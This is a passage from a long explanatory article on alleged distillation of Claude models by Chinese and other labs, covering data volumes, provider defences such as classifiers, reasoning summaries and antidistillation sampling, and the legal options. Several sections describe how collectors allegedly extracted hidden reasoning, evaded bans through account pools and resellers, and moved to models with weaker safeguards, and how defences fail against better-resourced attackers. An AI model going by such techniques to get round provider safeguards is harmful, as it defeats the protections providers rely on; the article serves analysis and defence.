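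Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 offers some support. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them brings a real improvement in agentic tests of coding, hacking or biology. Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its live service and compared the results with and without its defences. The biology results were mixed, but the defences clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, so training without the defences must have brought some improvement in those two areas.

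Anthropic chose the threshold of 10,000 transcripts, so the figure doesn't show how much a student model gains from that many. It does suggest that Anthropic considers quite small collections dangerous. If each transcript recorded a task of 50 exchanges, 10,000 transcripts would contain 500,000 exchanges, about 1/300 of Alibaba's alleged total.

Javaheri and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested its student models immediately after fine-tuning. Later reinforcement learning could enlarge or shrink the advantage gained from Claude's answers, because a model that never saw them would improve too. Anthropic's tests do not compare the finished models, which are the ones that matter for the accusation.

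### How much text 151 million exchanges could yield

Anthropic has not said how many tokens Alibaba collected. If Claude wrote an average of 2,000 tokens in each exchange, the total would be

151 million × 2,000 = 302 billion tokens

The total depends heavily on the assumed number of tokens per exchange. It would be about 76 billion tokens at 500 per exchange and about 755 billion at 5,000. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 when he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. At those rates, Alibaba would have collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. A lower figure seems safer for agents, since many of their replies contain just a short command or a small file edit.

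Even 302 billion tokens is far more than developers usually need for fine-tuning. It is about 75 times the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates for the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment, 47 times the 6.4 billion that CNAS cites for R1's own fine-tuning set, and 15 times the 20 billion in Olmo 3's set. Lambert thinks a set ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be reasonable, and a lab can also use a teacher's text in mid-training, a stage between initial training and fine-tuning that takes larger amounts. So Alibaba could have used most of the text if it had been good enough.

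Much of it probably wasn't. Some of the exchanges helped Alibaba's engineers with their own research, and agents fail at many tasks. Successful attempts at similar tasks repeat each other, and the text of an agent's work includes dead ends that a developer may not want a student to copy. Suppose that half the exchanges were meant as training data, that 40% of the text came from tasks that ended in a correct result, and that Alibaba kept a quarter of the rest after removing repetition and poor reasoning:

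302 billion × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 ≈ 15 billion tokens

These shares are guesses, but even after such heavy losses Alibaba would have had nearly four times as much text as DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. The alleged campaign was easily large enough to matter. Its effect would depend on whether Claude's answers demonstrated abilities Qwen lacked, and further exchanges of the same kind would have helped less and less.

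### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student trained only to imitate its teacher is trained to match it, and under the formula of Busbridge and colleagues the student always performs slightly worse. But some students in their experiments, which included teachers smaller than their students, ended with a lower loss than their teachers.

A student can also surpass its teacher if the lab discards the teacher's wrong answers. If Claude solves a certain kind of problem in 30% of attempts and a lab requests eight attempts at each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. The lab can then fine-tune its student on correct solutions to nearly all the problems, even though Claude fails most of them on the first try. A student that learned to generalize from these solutions would solve such problems more reliably than Claude. The lab can also combine several teachers, each chosen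 for what it does best, and then continue with reinforcement learning.

Lambert thinks something like this happened inside Anthropic. For a time its mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. He considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that Chinese models will surpass the best American ones this way. The White House said in an April 2026 memo that distilled models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The two views are compatible, since a student model can outperform its teacher at programming and still lack much of its knowledge of other subjects.

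Surpassing a teacher model is also easier than surpassing the frontier, because a lab can learn only from models it can access, and while it collects answers and trains, the teacher's developer is working on a successor. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A lag of that length would be expected if the labs behind the open-weight models relied on distillation, but also if they did their own research with fewer chips.

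Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a useful test because American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build it. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* ranks K3 alongside Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, but warns against taking such benchmark results at face value. Moonshot released K3 37 days after Fable 5 came out, and Lambert concludes that distilling Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could still have distilled Claude models released earlier. But if K3 does match Fable 5 at writing kernels, copying Fable 5 is unlikely to be the reason, and Moonshot must have developed some of that ability in other ways.

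### How to isolate Claude's contribution to Qwen

Comparing finished models can't show how much ability distillation passes on. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles. Distillation might produce that pattern, because programming and science may be easier to copy. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese labs put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

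CNAS describes a direct way to measure the effect of distillation: train the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders lack Alibaba's unfinished models, its training data and the collected answers, and CNAS puts the cost of full training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. Alibaba would have fewer obstacles. Developers often test a dataset by leaving it out of a smaller training run, so Alibaba may already know roughly how much Claude's answers helped.

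Anthropic could run a cheaper version, provided it has kept the replies it sent to the suspected accounts. It could take an open-weight Qwen base model from before the campaign and fine-tune several copies on answers to the same prompts. One copy would learn from Claude's replies, another from those of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, and a third from successful attempts by Qwen itself. A fourth would skip this fine-tuning. All four would then go through the same reinforcement learning. Two differences in their final scores would matter:

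total gain = score with Claude's answers − score without fine-tuning

gain over substitutes = score with Claude's answers − score with the best other answers

Suppose the copy without fine-tuning scores 50% on a programming test, the one trained on its own successes 58%, the one trained on DeepSeek's answers 62% and the one trained on Claude's answers 65%. Training on Claude's answers adds 15 points, which would support Anthropic's statement that distillation works. But it adds only 3 points more than training on DeepSeek's answers, which would support the sceptics' view that Alibaba could have managed without Claude. If DeepSeek's model had itself learned from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, the 3-point difference would understate how much Alibaba gained from Claude, so the test would also need a substitute that had not learned from Claude.

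The result would apply to the model and tasks in the experiment. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba keeps its strongest models closed. Their training may have made better or worse use of the same answers. But a published test of this kind would provide a numerical estimate for a claim that now rests mostly on the amount of traffic.

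## What providers can do to hinder it

A provider can't control what customers do with its model's answers after delivering them. To keep rivals from training on them, it has to choose its customers carefully, watch their requests for signs that they are collecting training data, or make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic does all three because it thinks no single safeguard is enough. Each measure also affects customers who have never tried to train a model.

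### Checking who the customer is

Anthropic asks only some users for identification. It says its systems can request it when they detect signs of resale, or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, and that it bans accounts that fail the check. In February it also announced stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that operators of fraudulent accounts exploited most. Honest students, researchers and founders therefore have to prove more about themselves.

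Identity checks are weakest against stolen credentials, because the account belongs to a real customer who would pass them. Anthropic says resellers often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. Banning such an account would also cut off the company whose key was stolen.

Banning accounts one at a time also achieves little against a network that keeps opening new ones. Zhipu allegedly rotated through 273 accounts in ten days. Anthropic therefore tries to link accounts to one organization and act against them together, but the traffic it attributes to Alibaba soon resumed through a second pool of accounts. Checks on accounts cannot stop a lab from buying other people's conversations with Claude, as SenseTime allegedly did.

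### Why one request reveals little

Requests are hard to judge by their content, as the harmless-looking data-analyst prompt in Anthropic's February post shows. A bank or a hospital could send the same prompt, and its wording would not reveal whether the sender planned to train a model on the reply. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about other common distillation methods, such as asking a model to explain how it graded an answer. Developers routinely do this to check the quality of their own products.

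Even a good classifier, a program that sorts requests into suspicious and ordinary ones, would wrongly flag many requests if it assessed each one separately. Suppose one request in 1,000 belongs to a distillation campaign, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of all others. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 from the campaign and 9,990 from other customers, so only about 8% of the flagged requests would be part of the campaign.

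A provider can detect collection more reliably by looking at many requests together. Among 100 requests from an honest customer, the same classifier would flag one on average, and if its mistakes were independent, the chance of ten or more flags would be less than one in ten million. Among 100 requests from a collector, it would flag about 90. If a reseller mixed each collecting request with nine ordinary ones, it would still flag about ten in 100. But if only one request in 100 belonged to the campaign, it would flag about two on average, which is hard to distinguish from an honest account.

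The classifier's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. An insurer that attaches the same data-analysis instruction to 50,000 claims sends repetitive, narrow, high-volume traffic. If the classifier mislabels one of these requests, it will probably mislabel the rest. Anthropic therefore looks for other signs, including coordinated activity across many accounts and attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning.

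A provider can compare requests only if it keeps them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days on Mythos 5, Fable 5 and later models that are at least as capable. The official reason is that hacking campaigns and weapons research may be visible only across many requests, but the same records would also help to detect distillation. The change is a loss for companies that had arranged for Anthropic to keep no data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, by a security blogger, predicts that some heavily regulated customers will leave.

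### Refusing requests and weakening answers

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as possible distillation, the request goes to a weaker Opus model and the user sees a notice of the switch. Anthropic's own apps do this automatically, but API customers get a refusal unless they have set up the switch themselves. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

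Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks on suspicion of distillation, even if Claude has written nothing. It says this disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges, though it doesn't publish the rates. The charge makes repeated probing more expensive for a lab that pays its own bills, but it deters a reseller with stolen payment cards less. Honest customers also have to pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake.

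When Fable 5 came out in June, mistakes were easy to find, at least in its biology filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic fixed that error within days. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations said they couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because they couldn't readily tell whether they were testing Fable or its substitute. These complaints concern Fable's safeguards in general and don't show how often the distillation classifier is wrong.

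A provider can also give worse answers on purpose. Anthropic planned to do this with Fable 5, though for requests for help building advanced AI models rather than for suspected distillation. In the original system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic said it would limit Fable's effectiveness without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations (quoted by the software developer Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

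If a provider keeps secret which answers are bad, a rival can't discard them, but honest customers can't identify them either. Fortune (2026) reported that a backlash began within hours of the release. Critics feared that academics could no longer measure the model or use it for research in the public interest, and Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", as Understanding AI recounts.

Anthropic backed down the next evening. The 11 June revision of its *System Card* (2026) specifies a visible switch to an Opus model in place of the hidden weakening. WinBuzzer (2026), which wrongly described the original plan as a response to suspected distillation, noted that visible safeguards may be easier to probe.

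The clearest reported success of refusing requests involves Zhipu. Before releasing its model GLM 5.3, Zhipu wanted to improve its models' hacking skills. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers built practice challenges from public collections of software vulnerabilities and then needed a strong model to solve them. They tried Fable, but its safeguards against hacking degraded the results, and they eventually gave up on it. Anthropic says it saw Zhipu employees switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

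So the safeguards protected Fable, but they did not keep Zhipu from collecting solutions. Zhipu got most of them from the other lab's model and used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade that model's answers. The security blogger considers GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5 but gives no test results. If that opinion is roughly right, Zhipu lost little by using other models instead of Fable.

Javaheri and colleagues consider Fable's hacking safeguards a sensible trade-off in that field. Anthropic had reasons to restrict hacking anyway, and it accepts that Fable will often switch to a weaker model when security professionals use it. It can't treat software engineering the same way, because many customers pay for it. Fable's classifiers restrict only one of the abilities Alibaba allegedly sought, kernel development, and only for certain non-standard chips.

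### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic has summarized Claude's reasoning by default since Opus 4, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Customers see a shorter account of what Claude considered, so developers have less information for working out why an agent went wrong. Summaries also have a benefit unrelated to distillation, since they can keep a model from revealing passwords and other secrets in its reasoning.

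Agents reveal more of their reasoning in the comments they write between actions, which explain things like why a test failed and which file to open next. Anthropic's newer defence sends any such comment of 50 to 500 tokens to its small Haiku 4.5 model, which replaces it with a shorter paraphrase. The user of a coding agent can still follow the work, but in less detail.

Neither defence covers reasoning that Claude writes in the answer itself. Anthropic was already summarizing the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 when Alibaba's software allegedly made them write it out in the visible reply. To prevent that, a provider needs a classifier that detects the instruction or a model that declines to follow it.

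Anthropic also has to protect Claude's full reasoning, because API customers receive it in encrypted form. Claude keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's program sends the whole conversation back each time, and Anthropic decrypts the earlier reasoning for Claude to use. Collectors discovered that changing the earlier conversation could lead Claude to reveal this reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before any piece of reasoning have changed since Claude produced it.

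The check first applied on Fable 5.1 and three other models, to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, the group in which Anthropic saw the most abuse. It applies to everyone on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Many legitimate programs also edit earlier messages. Some shorten the old parts of a long conversation to save money, and others insert a reminder and later remove it. Anthropic warns that even a link to an image can cause an error if the image changes between requests. Developers can have the API drop the affected reasoning instead of returning an error, but Claude may then use many more tokens. Anthropic has added its own features for shortening conversations and changing an agent's tools, so most of the burden should fall on developers who have to rewrite working software.

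On several recent models, Anthropic also accepts encrypted reasoning back only from the account that produced it or a linked account. This makes transcripts from a banned account less useful elsewhere. It also protects honest customers who share a transcript without realizing that its hidden reasoning contains private information. Someone who changes accounts mid-session gets a slower and more expensive reply, but no error.

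### Marking and altering the text

Providers can also change the wording or content of the answers. The mildest change is a watermark, such as the secret pattern of word choices described earlier. It may help a provider show later that a model learned from the text, though it doesn't stop anyone from training on it. Honest customers lose almost nothing if the alternative wordings are equally good. However, Javaheri and colleagues warn that such patterns often disappear when someone rephrases the text.

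Other changes are meant to make the answers less useful for training. Jiang tested several in March 2026, in the same experiment that measured the effect of removing the reasoning. It used 10,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 on general subjects. Jiang altered the 14-billion-parameter teacher's answers in nine ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on each version. Paraphrasing had another model reword every answer. Poisoning replaced a share of the answers with plausible wrong ones. Truncation cut every answer off at a fixed length. The last column shows how far each defence lowered the teacher's own scores, averaged over the three tests, which indicates how much worse the answers would be for honest customers.

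| Defence | Student's mathematics | Student's programming | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Average loss to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |
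| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

With 500 mathematics problems, a score near 68% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so most of the differences in that column could be chance. Removing the reasoning is the exception, but it also reduced the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, which would make the product useless for mathematics. The teacher had no separate hidden reasoning, so removing the written steps meant it had to answer without working through the problem. A provider that lets its model reason privately and withholds only the text would avoid this loss of accuracy.

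Poisoning is worse for honest customers than the average suggests. With 30% wrong answers, the teacher's mathematics score fell by almost a quarter. A lab distilling the model can check the answers with a program and discard the wrong ones, but a customer who doesn't know the answer may believe a wrong one.

In every row, Jiang compares final scores rather than how much each student improved through distillation. The student was already a capable model, so it could score well after training on poisoned answers partly because of what it knew beforehand. Both models also came from the same family, which may have made copying easier. On the other hand, Jiang assumed a naive attacker who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. A better-organized lab would presumably lose even less.

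Anthropic has tried something similar to poisoning. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaked source code for Claude Code showed the API could silently add descriptions of invented tools to a session's instructions. A rival's model trained on such sessions would presumably learn about tools that don't exist. The invented tools would matter little to a customer whose task didn't involve them, unless the tools confused Claude.

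### How a verdict depends on the attacker

Libon and colleagues tested a subtler way to spoil answers, called antidistillation sampling. The provider uses a small stand-in for the rival's student to estimate how much damage each possible next token would do in training, and makes the damaging ones more likely. In simplified form, the teacher's new probability for token i is

p′(i) = p(i) × exp(λ × h(i)) ÷ Σ p(j) × exp(λ × h(j))

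where p(i) is the original probability, h(i) is the estimated harm to the student and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ at zero, nothing changes. In the earlier example of a text that begins "Take the tablets with", the teacher gave "food", "water" and "milk" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the defence triples the weight of "milk" and leaves the others alone, the probabilities become 0.58, 0.17 and 0.25. The student sees "milk" two and a half times as often, and so does everybody else.

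In the original tests, settings that reduced the teacher's accuracy by about 20% reduced the student's by about 40%. The attacker in those tests asked each question once and trained on the unedited replies. Libon and colleagues used the same 5,231 school mathematics problems and the same models, but varied what the attacker could do. They describe an attacker by the number of requests it can send, the number of different questions it has, and the API features it can use.

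Simple clean-up of the collected text, which needs no further requests, raised the student's accuracy well above the published result. When the attacker could send at least twice as many requests as it had questions, it could ask again after a wrong answer, and the three weakest settings of the defence lost almost all their effect. Stronger settings spoil more answers, but they also force honest customers to ask again. If a weakened model were right 70% of the time on every question, a customer who could recognize a correct answer would need on average 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, requests to get one. Libon and colleagues argue that a fair test must allow the attacker at least as many requests as an honest customer would need. With that allowance, the student recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at the stronger settings too.

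The defence was also weaker when customers could supply the opening of the model's reply. Some providers offer this feature, which is useful for getting answers in a fixed format. It raised the student's accuracy by about five more percentage points, and at larger budgets it left the defence with almost no effect at any setting that kept the teacher reasonably useful. Anthropic removed the feature from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

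These results come from one defence and one set of fairly easy problems, but they suggest that whether a defence works depends on who is attacking. Anthropic says Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million requests in a day, and an operation of that size could ask every question several times.

### What happens after further training

The attackers in those tests stopped after distillation. A serious lab would probably continue with reinforcement learning, since Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone. In September 2026 they tested whether antidistillation sampling would still do any harm after the reinforcement learning. They used three strengths, which lowered the teacher's score by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level.

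Students trained on altered answers did worse immediately after distillation, but after reinforcement learning, those from the 10% and 30% settings had almost caught up with the student trained on normal answers. They also did better than a student that had gone through reinforcement learning without any distillation, so the altered answers were still useful to collect. The defence did lasting damage only at the 86% setting, and a teacher that had lost 86% of its ability would have no customers. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a provider to accept.

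The likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs only occasional successes to build on. Suppose training on normal answers would bring the student's success rate on hard problems to 5%, and training on altered answers brings it to only 4%. With 16 attempts at each problem, the share of problems with at least one success falls from 56% to 48%, so the student can still learn from nearly half the problems.

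Javaheri and colleagues also found that summarized reasoning gave little protection once the student had gone through reinforcement learning. They tested only small student models, with at most 3 billion parameters, and only on mathematics. A program can score every attempt at a mathematics problem, so reinforcement learning can correct what the student learned badly from its teacher. Legal advice can't be checked this way, so the damage from training on spoiled examples of it might last longer.

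Anthropic's own evaluation, in section 5.1.1 of its August risk report, covers more realistic work. The two kinds of summary were the defences that reduced the gains in coding and hacking, as mentioned earlier. But Anthropic measured its student models before any reinforcement learning, and in the Oxford group's experiments, measuring at that stage made defences look more effective than they were. Neither evaluation shows whether summaries still protect Claude's coding skills after a rival has finished training its own model.

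*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. A bug also weakened the paraphrasing of agents' comments in one product for a few days after Fable 5's launch. By the end of July, Fable 5 was the only model to which Anthropic had applied the defences it evaluated, so its results don't show how well it had protected the Opus models from which Alibaba allegedly collected reasoning.

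### Judging requests in batches

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that providers can't prevent distillation by altering individual answers, and should instead judge related requests in batches. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a lab that wants to train on it. If the provider leaves steps out, the mathematician gets a worse answer and may go to a competitor. If the provider keeps the steps and changes only their form, the lab can still learn from them.

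The evidence from paraphrasing and the failure of altered text after reinforcement learning both support their argument. It is weaker for abilities that few honest customers need, as they acknowledge in the case of hacking. Even if they are right, response-level defences still have some value. A summary forces the lab to do extra work, and locking the earlier conversation blocks one way to get the full reasoning, with modest drawbacks.

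Batch-level detection has to be fast, though. At the peak rate Anthropic reports for Alibaba, a lab could collect 10,000 transcripts in about four hours, again assuming 50 exchanges in each. Anthropic uses that number of transcripts as its threshold for a successful attack. Javaheri and colleagues think current batch-level methods mostly find campaigns in hindsight. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign produced more than 13 million exchanges in all.

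Some collections may also never look like a batch. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. Because real people wrote the requests for ordinary purposes, a classifier would find very little suspicious in their content. A provider would have to notice what the accounts had in common, such as how they were created or paid for, and it would risk punishing unrelated customers of the same reseller.

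A lab can also spread a campaign across several companies' models, and each provider then sees only part of it. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other AI labs and cloud providers. Zhipu's move from Fable to a competitor's model shows why Anthropic needs their help, since a lab that runs into strong safeguards at one provider can continue at another with weaker ones.

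## Where permitted distillation ends and what the law says

Anthropic sells Claude's answers and lets customers train some kinds of model on them. Its complaint against Alibaba therefore depends on where that permission ends, and on whether going beyond it breaks a law or only a contract.

### The four conditions in Anthropic's definition

Anthropic defines "illicit distillation" by four conditions: industrial scale, concealment, replication in another model and lack of the owner's permission. It adds that fraud typically makes such campaigns possible, but does not include fraud in the definition.

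Replicating abilities in another model can't be wrong in itself, because all distillation does that, including Anthropic's own. That condition only separates distillation from other misuse. For example, the operators of the fake dating apps in the September report also reached Claude secretly through Chinese resellers, and had it write about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, but they wanted the messages themselves and had no interest in training a model on them.

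A larger campaign does more harm, but a small one can still be wrong. Anthropic does not say how many exchanges make a campaign industrial, and its total for Xiaomi is less than 1/300 of its total for Alibaba. A start-up that secretly trained a rival chatbot on 5,000 of Claude's answers would break the same rule that Alibaba allegedly broke. A developer that distils its own model may generate far more text without wronging anyone.

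Concealment suggests that the people collecting the answers knew Anthropic would refuse them. If they hid by using false names or stolen cards, that was a separate wrong. Collecting the answers openly would still not have given them permission. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early chatbots trained on text from OpenAI's GPT models. Both teams published what they had done, so Anthropic's definition would not cover their work, regardless of whether OpenAI's terms allowed the training.

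The remaining condition, authorization, matters most. With Anthropic's permission, the 151 million exchanges would just be a very large purchase. But this condition lets the model's owner decide what is illicit, without establishing why the owner should have that power. Many authors and publishers also object to AI developers training on their work, and developers have replied that they don't need permission.

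How the customer got access is a firmer basis for the complaint. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a paper on the website of the National University of Singapore's law faculty, argues that the legal stakes depend on how the student model's developer got access to the teacher model and which contracts or statutes governed that access.

### Cases near the boundary

The table applies the four conditions to several cases. The entries for named companies describe allegations, which come from Anthropic except in xAI's case.

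| Case | Industrial scale | Covert | Unauthorized | Abilities replicated in another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab distils its own model | Often | No | No | Yes |
| A customer trains a small summarizer on Claude's answers | No | No | Unclear | One narrow ability |
| SenseTime buys transcripts from data vendors | Not stated | Yes, towards the users | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax runs an undisclosed reselling service | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Anthropic infers this |
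| Moonshot and DeepSeek pass their users' requests to Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only from exchanges they saved |
| Xiaomi replays its users' sessions through Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI trains coding models on Claude's answers | Unknown | In part | Yes | Yes |

It is unclear whether customers may train a small summarizer on Claude's answers. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists summarization tools among the models that customers may train this way, but it also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is what supervised fine-tuning does. The contract itself bars only competing models. A hospital that trains a small model to summarize its own discharge notes doesn't compete with Anthropic, but a company that sells such a summarizer might, since customers also pay to use Claude for summarizing. Courts often interpret an unclear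 term against the company that wrote it, but Anthropic's contract excludes that rule.

The vendors that allegedly supplied SenseTime had collected the conversations from people using Claude through other companies' apps and routing services. SenseTime did not need to deceive Anthropic to get these conversations, and it may have had no contract with Anthropic that covered them. The people who wrote the requests have a stronger complaint about the purchase than Anthropic does. But SenseTime itself had to use Claude to get the help it allegedly received with its distillation software and training runs.

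The case against MiniMax depends on an inference about its motive. Anthropic says the shell company behind MiniMax's reselling service does not disclose its owner and offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax wanted to collect customers' exchanges for training. MiniMax could also have run the service for profit, because customers in China can buy Chinese models directly but need a reseller for Claude. MiniMax's much larger alleged campaign in February makes Anthropic's explanation more likely, but Anthropic does not describe MiniMax training a model on these exchanges.

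DeepSeek, like Moonshot, allegedly passed off Claude's answers as its own model's. It picked out users of certain coding tools, including Claude Code, and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus. This deceives customers even if the lab keeps nothing, but it is distillation only if the lab saves the answers and trains on them. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of the answers and that both labs built systems to extract Claude's reasoning.

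Xiaomi allegedly saved its users' sessions with its MiMo models, ran the sessions through Claude afterwards and used the results for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It did not show users Claude's answers. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of one model to gather more sessions, because most of the distillation traffic began as the trial was ending. The timing is consistent with this, but companies also extend free trials to attract customers.

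American developers, including the makers of Olmo 3, have also trained on other companies' models. According to WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026), Elon Musk's xAI allegedly trained coding models on Claude's answers for months. Anthropic cut off xAI's access in January 2026, but xAI may have continued through personal accounts and another company's coding assistant. If these unproven reports are true, xAI broke the same rule as the Chinese labs and, after January, also got around a ban.

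Fudan University also cites Cursor, an American coding tool whose Composer 2 model turned out to be built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This is a poor parallel because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's parameters for others to build on, so Cursor didn't have to evade any access restriction. Critics mainly objected that Cursor hadn't mentioned Kimi when it launched Composer 2. China's government has made the broader accusation that American companies train on examples from Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

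### Breach of the terms of service

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". They also forbid unapproved resale, reverse engineering, and helping anyone else do these things. These terms are broader than the definition of illicit distillation because they apply at any scale, with or without concealment. They also cover the help that Claude allegedly gave Alibaba's engineers with their training systems, although most of that help was not distillation.

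To win a contract claim, Anthropic would have to show that Alibaba had agreed to these terms, had broken them and had caused it a loss. If a reseller opened the accounts, Alibaba might never have had a contract with Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to argue that the reseller acted as Alibaba's agent, or that Alibaba knowingly induced the reseller to break its own contract. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that proxy networks make enforcement a problem of evidence, because the provider must prove who acted, under which account, with what intent and measurable harm.

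Even a clear win might bring Anthropic little money. The terms exclude damages for lost profits, which would be Anthropic's main loss if Qwen took its customers. They also limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If Alibaba's exchanges had cost an average of five cents each, the fees for all 151 million would total about $7.6 million. That would be a small price for a company of Alibaba's size if Claude's answers improved Qwen at all. The limit could be even lower if the fees had been charged to a stolen card.

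Anthropic wrote these limits mainly to protect itself from its customers' claims, but they apply to both sides. Anthropic could avoid them by proving fraud, because California's Civil Code does not let anyone use a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud. An order to stop using Claude or its answers would not depend on the amount of damages, and the terms leave both sides free to ask a court for one.

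### Fraud and computer misuse

To win a civil fraud claim in California, Anthropic would have to prove that someone knowingly lied to it to gain access, that it reasonably relied on the lie, and that it suffered a loss. Anthropic could use the account details to prove the lie, and its claim would be strong if Alibaba's staff supplied them. If resellers supplied them, Anthropic would have to show that Alibaba at least knew about the deception and took part in it.

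Prosecutors could consider wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. They would have to persuade a court that access to Claude, or its answers, counts as property. Paying the full price would not necessarily be a defence, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that using a material lie to induce a transaction can be fraud even if the liar did not intend the victim to lose money. Anyone who used stolen cards or API keys could face simpler charges.

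The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it illegal to obtain information from a computer "without authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not violated the act when he took money to search a licence-plate database, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, argues in a commentary that ordinary breaches of terms of service therefore generally fall outside the act, but that using false identities or otherwise getting round access limits could support a civil or criminal claim.

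A case about Facebook more closely resembles what Anthropic alleges. Power Ventures collected data from Facebook with the consent of Facebook's users. When Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its network addresses, Power Ventures switched to new ones. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California held that Power Ventures acted without authorization after Facebook clearly withdrew permission. Anthropic says it banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts and the traffic quickly moved to a second. Alibaba could reply that a reseller made the switch and that its own staff never received a ban, though Anthropic's public refusal to serve Chinese companies would weaken that reply.

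*License to Distill*, by the investor Variant, similarly distinguishes users the lab has explicitly banned from users who sell records of their own sessions. A programmer with a valid account who sells those records may be breaking Anthropic's terms but is not a hacker.

A civil claim under the act also requires a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, which the cost of investigating thousands of accounts would exceed. Anthropic generally has two years to sue, so it has until at least mid-2028 for the exchanges it counted from May to July 2026. Of the American laws in question, this act and the fraud laws fit the allegations best, because they concern the deception and the evaded ban, regardless of what Alibaba did with the answers.

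### Trade secrets

American politicians and executives who call distillation theft usually have trade secrets in mind. To win a trade secret claim under federal law, the owner must show that the information is valuable because others don't know it, that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that someone acquired or used it by improper means.

Claude's ordinary answers would probably fail the first test, since Anthropic sells them to any accepted customer and its contract treats them as the customer's confidential information. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes a bolder theory, in which the secret is everything the model learned through billions of dollars of training, and distillation extracts it piece by piece. Under this theory, the answers taken together would be secret even if each one were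 public.

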